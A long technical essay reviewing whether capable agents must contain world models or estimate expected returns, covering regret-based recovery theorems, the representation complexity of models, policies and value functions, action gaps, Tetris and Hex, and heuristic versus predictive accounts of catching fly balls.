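Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement that agents be competent on every goal with a requirement that their average regret be low. His agents may randomise and may see only part of the state. In his tests, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a fixed series of actions, and the environment then carries out those actions. If the event has a probability of 0.9, the right bet wins 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%, so each percentage point of probability that the agent gives to the wrong bet adds about 0.89 percentage points to its proportional regret. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent bets wrongly when the event's probability is far from 50%. For example, if average regret is 0.05 and half the tests have probabilities above 0.75 or below 0.25, the agent can choose the wrong bet at most 15% of the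 time, on average, in those tests.

The same calculation gives a result about memory. Suppose a rat sees a light on the left or right and then walks to a junction that always looks the same, where food is on the side of the light 90% of the time. If the rat's internal state at the junction is the same after either light, it chooses the same way both times, and its regret averages at least 0.44. Any agent with lower average regret must have a different internal state at the junction depending on which light it saw. Unlike the results on transition probabilities, this result concerns the agent's internals. But the internal state could simply record which light came on, without representing any probability.

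Bets of this kind don't fully reveal the probabilities either. An optimal agent bets the same way on an event with a probability of 0.6 as on one with 0.9, and Nayebi proves that such bets can't in general distinguish two environments with different probabilities. He then adds a lottery, in which the agent can either bet on the event or take a ticket with a known probability of winning. The tester varies that probability, and the point at which the agent switches shows how likely the event is. With ten tickets at evenly spaced probabilities and an agent with no regret, the typical error of the estimate is at most 0.05.

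If a win is worth 1 point, a bet's expected return equals its chance of winning. The tester knows the value of the lottery ticket, and can therefore use the lottery to recover the level of expected return, which the choices of an agent with a single goal don't determine.

Nayebi stresses that what his theorems require of an agent depends on the tasks. No theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. For example, doing well on bets about the junction does not show that an agent models the door.

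### From a model to an expected return

Except in the lottery, these procedures recover transition probabilities, and calculating an expected return from them takes another step. For a goal, the natural reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discount, so the expected return is the probability of success. If the robot has three pushes to get through the sticking door, the true transition probability gives it a 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 0.73 chance of success. The sticking door is therefore slightly better than another entrance that is open 70% of the time.

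An outsider who has the transition table can solve the linear equations of the last section for any policy that depends only on the current state, or run value iteration to find the best such policy. Policies with memory need a larger table that includes the memory in the state. The outsider sets the goals and works out the transitions from the agent's choices, so the rewards and transitions no longer have to come from elsewhere.

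Errors in the table grow when the outsider combines probabilities. If the estimate for the door were 0.23, which the bound allows at depth 41 and a δ of 0.2, the calculated chance of getting through in three pushes would be 0.54, and the other entrance would look much better. The robot may still choose correctly, because the theorem bounds the error in the outsider's table and does not directly bound errors in the robot's own calculations, if it makes any.

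### What "contains" means

The title of the 2025 paper suggests that the agent contains the model. Richens and colleagues are more careful when discussing limitations, writing that the theorem shows a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. In this report's terms, they prove that the model is recoverable, but they add that it must be encoded in the network's activity, because the policy is a function of that activity.

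This last step is weaker than it sounds, because the model is spread across the answers to many questions. When the robot answers the question with k = 7, its internal activity only has to determine which way to turn, and a probe might find nothing else there. The 0.35 comes from comparing the answers for different values of k.

A controller can pass the whole test by looking up stored answers, without calculating a probability or an expected return. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 20 questions for each combination, a table of 40,000 entries could store every answer. The entries for the door would be "many" up to k = 6 and "few" from there on, so the position of the change encodes the probability.

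Such a table could cover the goals the proof uses but not all the goals in the theorem, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. A controller of realistic size that handled them all would have to compute most of its answers, and the obvious way is to store the transition probabilities once and calculate the chance of success from them. This seems to me the best reason to expect very general agents to estimate outcomes internally, but it is an argument about efficiency and not part of the proof.

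Richens and colleagues are also wary of testing whether a network uses a model by altering its internal representation. They argue that assuming its behaviour will change consistently comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. The test would be circular if researchers took that consistency for granted, but in practice they measure it, and a network can fail to show it.

Part of the difficulty is the term "world model" itself. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the term's meaning surprisingly ambiguous and says that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

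### Which controllers meet the assumptions

These theorems don't apply to thermostats or Go programs, which have one goal each. A game of Go also ends, whereas the theorem requires an agent that can always return to any state. The closest match is a family of trained agents that take instructions in temporal logic, the formal language Richens and colleagues use to specify goals. Some of these agents can follow new instructions without further training. Animals and language models pursue many goals, but they see only part of their surroundings, usually have deadlines and often can't undo a mistake.

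The requirement of uniform competence is the hardest to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is suboptimal and its actions depend only on the current state and the goal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal deep enough that the agent fails to meet the bound δ. Many sequences need memory, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. For example, a robot without memory can't push a door and later pull it from the same spot. Lu and colleagues also point out that real agents are good at some parts of their environment and bad at others. Whether an agent completes a task on a website may depend on a single step, such as logging in.

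They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. For the door, with 20 attempts and a δ of 0.2, their bound on the error is about 0.12, close to the earlier one. Most of it comes from the failure rate, and that part doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. Their algorithm also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it. It suits an auditor who already knows how the website or building behaves and wants to find out which parts the agent has learned.

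## Judging whether the policy or the value function is harder to represent

A network of fixed size can represent only functions that are simple enough for it, so what it learns may depend on whether the policy, the action-value function Q or the model is simplest in its environment. If Q is simplest, a small network that performs well probably computes something like Q and chooses the action with the highest value. If the policy is simpler, training can produce a network that represents the policy without representing Q.

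In a corridor of 1,000 squares with the same two exits, the best policy is to go left from squares 1 to 499 and right from the rest. This policy has one boundary, whereas V rises towards the ends in two separate curves. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the complexity of these boundaries and the complexity of the optimal values as separate quantities. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, notes that either the policy or V can be easier to learn. The policy is easier where the best action is fairly clear, because V must still account for all the later rewards.

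### Counting straight pieces

Most networks in reinforcement learning compute piecewise linear functions. If the input is a single number, a network with one hidden layer of d units computes a function with at most d + 1 pieces, so the number of pieces in a function is a rough guide to the size of network it needs. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) uses this measure to construct an environment with a simple model and a very complicated policy.

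The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 deletes the first digit after the point and shifts the others one place left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 in place H, where H = 1/(1 − gamma). The controller earns 1 point whenever the first digit is 1, and action 1 carries a small penalty. Every digit eventually reaches the front, so turning a 0 in place H into a 1 earns a point later. At a gamma of 0.75, H is 4, and the new 1 reaches the front four steps later, when it is worth 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, more than the penalty of 0.21. The shift moves digit H + 1 into place H, so the best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0.

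The dynamics model has at most three linear pieces per action. The optimal policy switches actions every time binary digit H + 1 of the state changes, so it has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 at a gamma of 0.75 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at 0.99. The optimal Q is a fractal. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise-linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, and so does any piecewise-linear Q whose greedy policy earns that much. The policy and Q are therefore both hard to represent here, and only a controller that searches with the model can compensate for a network that is too small.

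The result depends on how the controller receives the state. If it received the binary digits themselves, it would need only one of them, and the policy would be about as simple as a policy can be.

Dong and colleagues also found complicated optimal policies in randomly generated environments, which had a horizon of ten steps and at most four pieces in the model for each action. Of 1,000 such environments, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. When they made the model fluctuate more, 68.7% had one with more than 1,000. In one environment, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and Q had about 40,000. A Q-learning network with 16,384 hidden units failed to get close to the best return there after a million runs, which they attribute to a lack of expressive power. However, a network of that width can have up to 16,385 pieces, which is too few for the exact Q but far more than the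 policy needs. The network could therefore have represented a Q that ranked the actions correctly everywhere, though training didn't find one.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, objected that counting pieces is not rigorous and doesn't apply to functions in general, so they measured complexity with circuits. A circuit passes input bits through gates that compute AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, much like the number of layers in a network. A function has constant-depth circuits if the depth can stay the same as the input length n grows, while the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

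Such circuits can check whether all n bits are 1, or look up the bit at a given address. They can't compute whether the number of 1s is odd, as Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the 1980s, or whether more than half the bits are 1.

Zhu and colleagues turn the odd-or-even problem into an environment. The state is a row of n bits, and each action picks two bits and flips both. The controller has n steps and earns 1 point for every step it spends with all bits at 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. From 101101, the controller can clear the row in two moves and earn 4 points in the remaining steps, but from 100101 it can never earn anything. A circuit that computed V would therefore tell odd from even, so no constant-depth circuits can compute V, or Q. Constant-depth circuits can compute the model and an optimal policy, which flips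 the first two 1s, or leaves the row alone if there are fewer than two.

Their main construction covers a much broader family. The state has n pattern bits and a counter that points to one of them. One action moves the counter on, and the other flips the bit it points to. The controller earns points once the pattern matches a target and the counter has reached its end. In their proof, Zhu and colleagues give an optimal policy that flips the current bit if it differs from the target and otherwise moves the counter on. This policy checks only one bit at a time. The value of the starting state is n + 1 minus the number of mismatched bits, so with seven bits and three mismatches it is 5. Computing it means counting the mismatches, which constant-depth circuits can't do.

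### Problems too hard for any fixed number of layers

Neural networks can count because each unit sums its inputs. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can therefore represent the model, the policy and the values of the counter environment. An environment has to involve problems harder than counting to show a gap in representation difficulty that matters for neural networks.

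P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take far longer. Every problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. P-complete problems are the hardest in P in a similar sense, and a computer probably can't solve them much faster by working on many parts at once. A network with few layers does nearly all its work in parallel, so it probably can't solve these problems when the input is long.

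Feng and Zhong build one environment from each kind. In the first, the state contains a logical formula with n clauses, such as "x or y or not z". The controller can give up on its first move and earn 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables to true or false one by one, and earns 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. Checking a finished formula is easy, so the model is simple. But the right first move depends on whether any setting makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. At the start, V is 1 if such a setting exists and 0.5 if not, so both the policy and the values are hard.

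In the other environment, the state contains a circuit of n gates, each marked 0, 1 or unknown. An action names a gate, and the environment fills in its output if its inputs are known. The controller succeeds if the final gate outputs 1. An optimal policy names the lowest-numbered gate with known inputs and an unknown output, which a constant-depth circuit can find. The value at the start depends on the output of the whole circuit, which is P-complete to compute.

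| Environment | Model | Best policy | Optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits (Dong and colleagues) | At most 3 pieces per action | 2^(H+1) pieces | Fractal |
| Counter and pattern (Zhu and colleagues) | Constant-depth circuits | Constant-depth circuits | Need counting, which networks can do |
| Logical formula (Feng and Zhong) | Constant-depth circuits | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit evaluation (Feng and Zhong) | Constant-depth circuits | Constant-depth circuits | P-complete |

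The circuit environment is the clearest formal case of perfect control without an estimate of return. The controller plays every run optimally without predicting the outcome, because the best move is the same either way and the environment computes the result. If the usual beliefs about P-complete problems are right, then for long enough inputs a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can play perfectly but can't compute the exact values.

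The policy is easier to represent than the values here only because the controller has no alternative to continuing the run. If it could quit for a reward of 0.5, the best first move would depend on whether the circuit will output 1, and the policy would be as hard to represent as the values. The level of expected return would then matter, as it does with Nayebi's lottery tickets.

Feng and Zhong suggest that the model is usually easiest to represent, then the policy, then the values. They prove only part of this ordering in general. If the number of actions isn't too large, the optimal Q can't be substantially easier to represent than an optimal policy, because a small circuit that can count can get the policy by comparing the entries of Q. The model can be hard to represent even when the values are trivial, as in an environment full of complicated scenery that never affects the reward.

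### Measurements on simulated robots

Both groups also fitted networks to data from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use for walking and balancing tasks. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments, then fitted networks with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 128 units to predict the next state, the reward and Q. They divided each squared error by the average square of the quantity being predicted, so that predicting zero everywhere scores 1. In every environment, the error for Q was much larger than for the next state or the reward. Q still had the largest error when they took it from a different algorithm or estimated it by averaging simulated runs.

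Feng and Zhong added the policy to the comparison. They used four environments, including a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", with datasets of 30,000 to 300,000 steps, and scaled the errors so that always predicting the average gives an error of 1. For every size of network and dataset, Q had the largest error, followed by the policy, and the next state and the reward had the lowest.

I would not read too much into these rankings. The policy came from a trained network, so some network of moderate size can represent it. A robot's state changes little from one time step to the next, so a network that copies the current state may predict the next one fairly well. The errors also don't measure how much return a robot would lose by acting on the fitted function.

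Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic environment whose optimal Q-function was too complicated for a large network, and found none. Their candidates included a humanoid reaching given goals and a robot hand turning a cube. With enough training data, a model-free learner reached the best known performance in all of them.

### From the theorems to a trained network

The circuit theorems describe how the required size grows as n increases without limit. They give no threshold for a particular n, so we can't use them to determine whether a network with a billion parameters is large enough for a particular game. They also require the right answer on every input, while a near-optimal controller can be wrong on some. For example, each formula in the formula environment has as many clauses as variables. If we drew such formulas at random, simple rules could find a solution to nearly all of them,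 so a small program that never gave up would earn close to the best return.

Trained networks also tend to be less complex than their size allows. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reviews evidence that extra depth adds far less complexity in practice than it could in theory. Training may therefore seldom find a function even if the network could represent it.

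Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the theory to language models in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They trained critics to predict how often a model with 8 billion parameters would solve a maths problem, given the start of its answer. Critics that output a number in one pass had about the same error at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied sharply between random seeds. Critics that wrote out reasoning first did better at every size and improved as they grew. The squared error fell from 0.067 to 0.053 on problems like those in training, and from 0.052 to 0.025 on problems from a harder competition.

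The theory would predict this if computing the values takes many sequential steps, since writing out reasoning adds such steps. However, the reasoning critics also used more computation, were trained differently and received information about the model they were judging. Any of these could account for part of the improvement.

### Right choices from wrong values

A controller that picks the action with the largest estimated Q only needs its estimates to rank the best action first. The action gap is the difference between the best action's Q and the next best. In the four-square corridor, the gaps under the best policy are 2, 0.5, 3 and 6 at squares 1 to 4. A robot whose estimates were all wrong by up to 0.2 would still choose correctly everywhere. If they were wrong by up to 0.9, it could choose wrongly only at square 2, where it would lose half a point.

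Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why agents often perform very close to the optimum while their value estimates are still far off. He proved that the loss is at most a constant times ε^(1+ζ), where ε is the largest error in Q and ζ measures how rare small gaps between action values are. If ζ is 1, halving the error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter. Errors of size ε can change the choice of action only in states with a gap below 2ε. As ε shrinks, such states become rarer and mistakes in them lose less return. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) similarly notes that a small gap makes choosing the wrong action more likely, but the resulting regret is small.

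Without any assumption about the gaps, the guarantee is much weaker. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that small errors can't make a greedy controller arbitrarily bad. In a single state, the controller may overestimate a worse action by ε and underestimate the best one by ε, so its choice can cost up to 2ε. If the same thing happens at every later step, the discounted total is

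loss ≤ 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ)

With an error of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.99, the bound on lost return is 20. A problem with one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0.8 at every step, can reach this bound. Q is 100 for the better action and 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8 for the other. Errors of 0.1 can make both estimates 99.9. A controller that always breaks the tie in favor of the worse action then gets a return of 80 instead of 100, so an error of 0.1% in Q reduces the return by 20%.

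Good choices depend on how large the errors in the estimated values are compared with the gaps between the values of different actions, so accurate values are neither necessary nor sufficient. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that noise does most harm when it is about as large as the gap. If the gap is much larger than the noise, the controller rarely picks the wrong action, and if it is much smaller, the wrong action reduces return only slightly. Errors that spread from one state to another during learning can still make a clearly bad action look best.

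Experiments in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggest that low discount factors lead to poor learning because the size of the action gap varies too much from state to state, rather than because the gaps are too small, as is commonly believed.

Some engineers deliberately distort the values a network learns. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changed the learning rule to lower the values of worse actions while keeping the best action ranked first, and the resulting controllers performed significantly better. A network trained this way chooses actions using numbers that are not the true expected returns, so a probe fitted to the true returns might not detect those numbers.

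### Tetris

In Tetris, pieces fall onto a board ten columns wide and twenty rows high, and completed rows disappear. The board has around 10^60 configurations. A standard controller scores each board it could produce with the current piece, then picks the placement with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of about twenty features, such as column heights and the number of holes.

In 1996, Dimitri Bertsekas and Sergey Ioffe chose the weights of a Tetris controller so that its score for a board would approximate the expected number of rows still to be cleared. The controller cleared about 3,200 rows per game. Ten years later, István Szita and András Lőrincz used the same features but didn't try to predict anything. Their program drew 100 sets of weights at random, played with each, kept the ten best and drew the next hundred from around those. This procedure, called the cross-entropy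 method, produced controllers that cleared about 350,000 rows per game.

The two scores have the same form, so the value learner could have found the weights that produced good play, but those weights were not the best at predicting the return. This is probably because a good player recovers from almost any ordinary board, so all these boards have nearly the same large value, and the small differences that decide a placement get lost in the errors. The cross-entropy controller still computes a score for each option and picks the largest, but the score only ranks boards and doesn't predict how many rows will follow, and multiplying every weight by ten wouldn't change any move.

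Victor Gabillon, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Bruno Scherrer conjectured in 2013 that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their values. They tested this with a method that estimates returns from simulated play and uses them to train a policy to choose good moves, without requiring the policy to reproduce the estimates. On the full-size board, the method did about as well as the cross-entropy method with around a sixth as many samples. It used the return estimates only during training, like a critic that is discarded afterward.

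### Hex, where the value is known and the strategy is not

Hex is played on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. A full board always contains exactly one winning connection, so there are no draws and one player must have a winning strategy.

John Nash showed in the late 1940s that the first player has a winning strategy in Hex. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they had moved second. If it ever called for a cell they already held, they could place a stone anywhere else, since an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

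With a reward of 1 for a win, the opening position is therefore worth 1 to the first player on every board size. Yet nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. Nash's argument gives V for the empty board but not Q for the possible first moves, so the player can't use it to choose where to put the first stone. A perfect first player would face only winning positions, so V would be 1 on every turn. A probe could "decode" this from any network by always outputting 1, and the only difficulty would be finding the moves.

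Hex is consistent with the result that Q can't be much easier than the policy, because we know only V, and only for the empty board. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

A policy can also be harder to represent than Q when it includes details that don't affect the return. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that imitate an expert. The expert may break ties arbitrarily or react to irrelevant parts of what it sees, and a learner that copies its actions has to reproduce these quirks. The paper describes a family of environments in which any set of policies that includes every possible expert must be exponentially large, while a two-dimensional set of functions includes every expert's Q.

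They then trained imitators in four simple control tasks. The expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Learners that copied the expert's actions did well at full width but got worse as the networks shrank. Learners that fitted a value function, and could query the expert for its action in the states they reached, performed well even with two units per layer. In a separate artificial environment with a huge number of equally good policies, this kind of learner soon matched the expert's return, although its behaviour never became more like the expert's.

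## Looking for a control rule that needs no prediction: catching a ball

A baseball outfielder usually starts running within half a second of the hit and often arrives just as the ball comes down. Predicting the landing place would require knowing the ball's speed and launch angle, and the effects of air, wind and spin. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that the world is too complex for people to model so precisely, and that they rely on heuristics, simple rules that respond to a few things they can see. Ball catching is a favourite example, and the best-studied case of skilled control that may involve no forecast. If the goal is a catch, a fielder's expected return is the probability of making it. A fielder who followed such a rule would compute neither this probability nor the landing place.

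### What the fielder sees

The physicist Seville Chapman worked out the geometry in 1968. Suppose a ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye height with horizontal speed v and returns to that height T seconds later. Without air resistance, its height above eye level after t seconds is (g/2) × t × (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Its horizontal distance from a fielder at the landing point is v × (T − t). The tangent of the ball's elevation angle α is the height divided by the distance, and the remaining time cancels:

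tan α = (g/2) t (T − t) / (v (T − t)) = gt / (2v)

If v is 10 m/s, the tangent grows by 0.49 every second until the ball arrives, however long the flight lasts. The table gives the tangent for a 3-second flight, in which the ball lands 30 m from the bat.

| Time (s) | Fielder at the landing point | Fielder 5 m too deep | Fielder 5 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
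| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| 2.5 | 1.23 | 0.61 | directly overhead |

For a fielder who is too deep, the growth slows from the start and reverses about 0.8 seconds before the ball lands. For one who is too close, the growth speeds up until the ball passes overhead. Either fielder could tell which way to run without knowing v, g or T.

If the deep fielder runs forward at a constant 1.67 m/s, fielder and ball reach the landing point together. The gap between them closes at 11.67 m/s, so the tangent is gt/(2 × 11.67), which grows steadily by 0.42 per second. The fielder could not choose that speed in advance without knowing where and when the ball will land, but McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, explain that any steady rate of growth will do. The distance to the ball equals its height divided by tan α, so if the tangent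 stays positive and finite while the height falls to zero, the distance must fall to zero too. A fielder who stands still for half a second and then keeps the tangent growing at the rate seen at that moment would speed up smoothly to about 2.3 m/s and meet the ball at 30 m.

Under a rule called optical acceleration cancellation, the fielder runs so that the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen in front of them moves at a constant speed. The height of the image is the tangent of the ball's elevation angle. The argument for this rule assumes that the fielder can run fast enough, but not that the ball follows a parabola. It therefore still holds with air resistance, which shortened one flight in the experiments from about 46 m to 36 m.

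### Other rules of the same kind

Gigerenzer's gaze heuristic is simpler still. The fielder looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. McLeod and Dienes show why this is a poor rule while the ball is still rising. If the deep fielder in the table fixed the angle after half a second, they would have to be 69 m from the bat one second later to keep it constant. That is 34 m further back, although the ball lands 5 m in front of where the fielder started.

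Balls hit to one side also require a rule for sideways movement. Under the constant bearing angle rule, the fielder runs so that the ball stays in the same compass direction. Sailors recognise a collision course by the same constant bearing. A generalised version of optical acceleration cancellation combines control of the vertical image with a similar rule for turning to follow the ball sideways. Under a fourth rule, the linear optical trajectory, the fielder runs so that the ball's image moves along a straight line, which ties the vertical and horizontal angles together. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014), in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball*, note two weaknesses of this rule. The image can follow a straight line even when the fielder misses, and it always follows one when the ball comes head on.

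### How people run

McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled fielders, each trying to catch about 50 balls from a machine 45 m away. The acceleration of the tangent of the gaze's elevation angle stayed close to zero, and any fielder who had to cover more than a metre or two was still running when he caught the ball. In another experiment, they sent balls to about the same place on a higher path, which took four seconds instead of three. The fielder could have used the extra second to arrive early and wait, but he ran more slowly and again arrived at the same time as the ball. McLeod and Dienes took this as a sign that fielders don't know where the ball will land, but conceded that fielders might know and not use the knowledge.

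Fink, Foo and Warren altered the paths of virtual balls in mid-flight, and people corrected their running as the optical rule requires. High pop-ups in baseball are a natural version of this test, because heavy backspin can make the ball loop near the top of its flight. In *Paradoxical pop-ups*, McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) simulated fielders who followed the rule under such balls. When a ball landed just behind him, the simulated fielder ran back, then forward, then back again. Professional infielders often waver like this, and former major-league players said the model matched their experience. The wavering is evidence only against accurate prediction, which would have sent them straight to the right place, because a fielder who predicts with a model suited to ordinary flights would misjudge these balls too.

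Researchers have also disagreed about whether people can see optical acceleration soon enough. Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets (2002) estimated that people notice it once the image's speed has changed by about 25%, and calculated that runners in an earlier experiment had started before that point in half the trials. Their calculation ignored air resistance, which makes the change build up sooner. Zaal, Bongers and colleagues included air resistance in *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* (2012) and found that runners started after the threshold was reached in 78% of cases, or 88% if the threshold is 20%.

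### A planner that obeys the rules

All this evidence concerns whether people's movements fit the rules, and a controller that forecasts can fit them too. *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) presents a simulated catcher that keeps an uncertain estimate of where it and the ball are. At each step, the catcher looks for the sequence of movements with the lowest expected cost over the rest of the flight. The cost combines the final distance from the ball, the catcher's uncertainty and the effort spent. The catcher makes the first movement, then plans again using what it sees. It also chooses where to look, and its view of the ball is noisier the further the ball is from the centre of its gaze. It runs more slowly backwards than forwards.

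This catcher chooses by comparing expected costs, so it uses an estimate of return. Belousov and colleagues tested it on a ball that flew 15 m in 3 seconds and landed about 6 m away, as in an earlier experiment with people. The tangent of the elevation angle grew linearly, the bearing stayed within 5 degrees, and the other two rules held about as precisely as they had for the human catchers. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, point out that the model neither measures nor represents any of the angles in the rules.

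We therefore can't tell whether a fielder plans by checking whether their running fits the rules. The result also supports the rules, because a fielder who knew only them would run much as the planner does, as long as they could reach the ball without looking away from it.

None of the four rules describes the simulated catch when the ball flies too far overhead for the catcher to reach it running backwards. The catcher turns away, sprints forwards, and turns back to the ball once close to the landing place. While it isn't looking, its uncertainty grows and its running depends on its forecast. The rules don't describe even the final steps, when the catcher is watching the ball again.

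Belousov and colleagues then varied two ratios in a case of this kind. The first was the catcher's reaction delay as a share of the flight time. An outfielder's delay of 0.2 seconds is 7% of a 3-second flight, but a ball reaches the catcher behind home plate in a fraction of a second. The second ratio was the size of the random disturbances to the ball's flight relative to the noise in what the catcher sees. With a long delay and a predictable flight, the simulated catcher turned towards the predicted spot and ran there as fast as it could. As the flight became less predictable, it turned back to look more often, because long forecasts had become little better than guesses. When the delay and the disturbances were both large, it missed. When it started where it could keep the ball in view and the flight was unpredictable, it tracked the ball all the way.

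These are simulations, and there is less evidence that people turn and run, though Willie Mays did for a famous catch in the 1954 World Series. Postma and colleagues fitted eight people with eye trackers and fired balls that landed up to 9 m behind them. Participants watched the ball 95% of the time on trials where they caught it and 93% of the time on trials where they gave up. This is consistent with a rule that needs constant watching, but someone who forecasts the ball's path might also keep watching to improve the forecast. Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest testing people with overhead balls because the planner and the rules predict different behaviour for them.

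A controller may also chase a target even when it can predict where the target is going. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, study an agent that receives enough information at the start to determine the target's whole path. If the agent is penalized only for effort and for its final distance from the target, the best course is a straight line towards the target's final position. If it is also penalized for its distance from the target along the way, the best course is a chase, even though the agent has the same information.

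Vastola and Rajan's formulas also require a forecast of the target but not an estimate of return. Suppose the target will end up 10 m away, and the penalties for effort and for missing are such that the agent should cover nine-tenths of the distance. The agent has to know the 10 m but, as with the linear-quadratic regulator, it does not need the value. It learns by REINFORCE, and in the limit they analyse, its average updates are the same whether or not it also learns a value function. However, the agent commits to its entire path at the start and its observations are free of noise, so the model is weak evidence about a fielder who keeps watching the ball.

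The form of a controller's input matters here too, as it did in the environment built from binary digits. In *No free lunch in ball catching*, Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) compared controllers that use positions in space with controllers that use angles. They concluded that a predictive model neither guarantees nor prevents success, and that the two approaches differ mainly in this choice of input.

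### Changing gravity

The optical rule has no term for gravity, whereas a forecast of the landing place must assume some value for it. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, used this difference to separate the two accounts. Their predictive model starts from the fact that a ball launched with vertical speed u is in the air for 2u/g seconds. The fielder can't see u directly, but someone who knows the ball's real size s can work out its distance from its angular size θ. Multiplying the distance by the rate at which the elevation angle rises, α̇, gives u, so at launch

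time remaining = 2 s α̇ / (g θ)

A 22 cm football 40 m away spans about 0.0055 radians. If its elevation angle is rising at 0.43 radians per second, the formula gives 3.5 seconds. Multiplying that time by the ball's sideways and forward speeds gives the landing place. The model updates these estimates throughout the run.

They tested it on eleven people in virtual reality. Each ball started 40 m away and would land 3 m from the participant's starting point, in one of ten directions, after 3.15 to 3.85 seconds. Gravity was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger, and the ball was normal size, 10% smaller or 10% larger. Participants ran towards the ball, which vanished after 90% of its flight, and pressed a button when they thought it had come down to eye height. Each participant did 900 trials and got no feedback.

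When simulated gravity was stronger than Earth's, people moved away from the ball, whereas the optical rule would have them move forward. The model predicts this if people rely partly on Earth's gravity and so overestimate the remaining flight time. The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity 0.81. With these weights, a person would estimate a 3.5-second flight under 10% stronger gravity at 3.56 seconds. Aguado and López-Moliner also fitted a controller based on the optical rule, but even with extra adjustable parameters it could not reproduce the differences in people's paths between gravities.

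The ball's size had little effect on the running paths, but size and gravity both shifted the button presses in the direction the model predicts. The presses suggest a greater reliance on Earth's gravity (a weight of about 0.5) than the running does, perhaps because the ball was no longer visible.

This is the best evidence that people's running depends on a forecast, but it has weaknesses. Participants had to judge when a ball they couldn't see would arrive, which requires an estimate of time and may have encouraged them to make one while they ran. The sample was small, and the simulation had no air resistance. The experiment doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the predictive model and the optical rule produce almost the same paths under normal gravity. *The earlier you know, the smoother you act* (2026), a study of juggling, still cites support for both accounts of interception.

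### Knowing that a ball is out of reach

Even if the optical rule fully explains how people run, they can't use it to judge whether they will reach the ball in time. For a fielder standing still at launch, the optical acceleration is −g × e/D², where D is the fielder's distance from the bat and e is how far the fielder is behind the landing point. It is −0.04 per second squared both for the fielder in the table, who is 35 m away and 5 m too deep, and for one who is 105 m away and 45 m too deep. Both would run forward under the optical rule, but if both balls stay up for 3 seconds, the first fielder has to average 1.7 m/s and the second 15 m/s, which is faster than any human can run.

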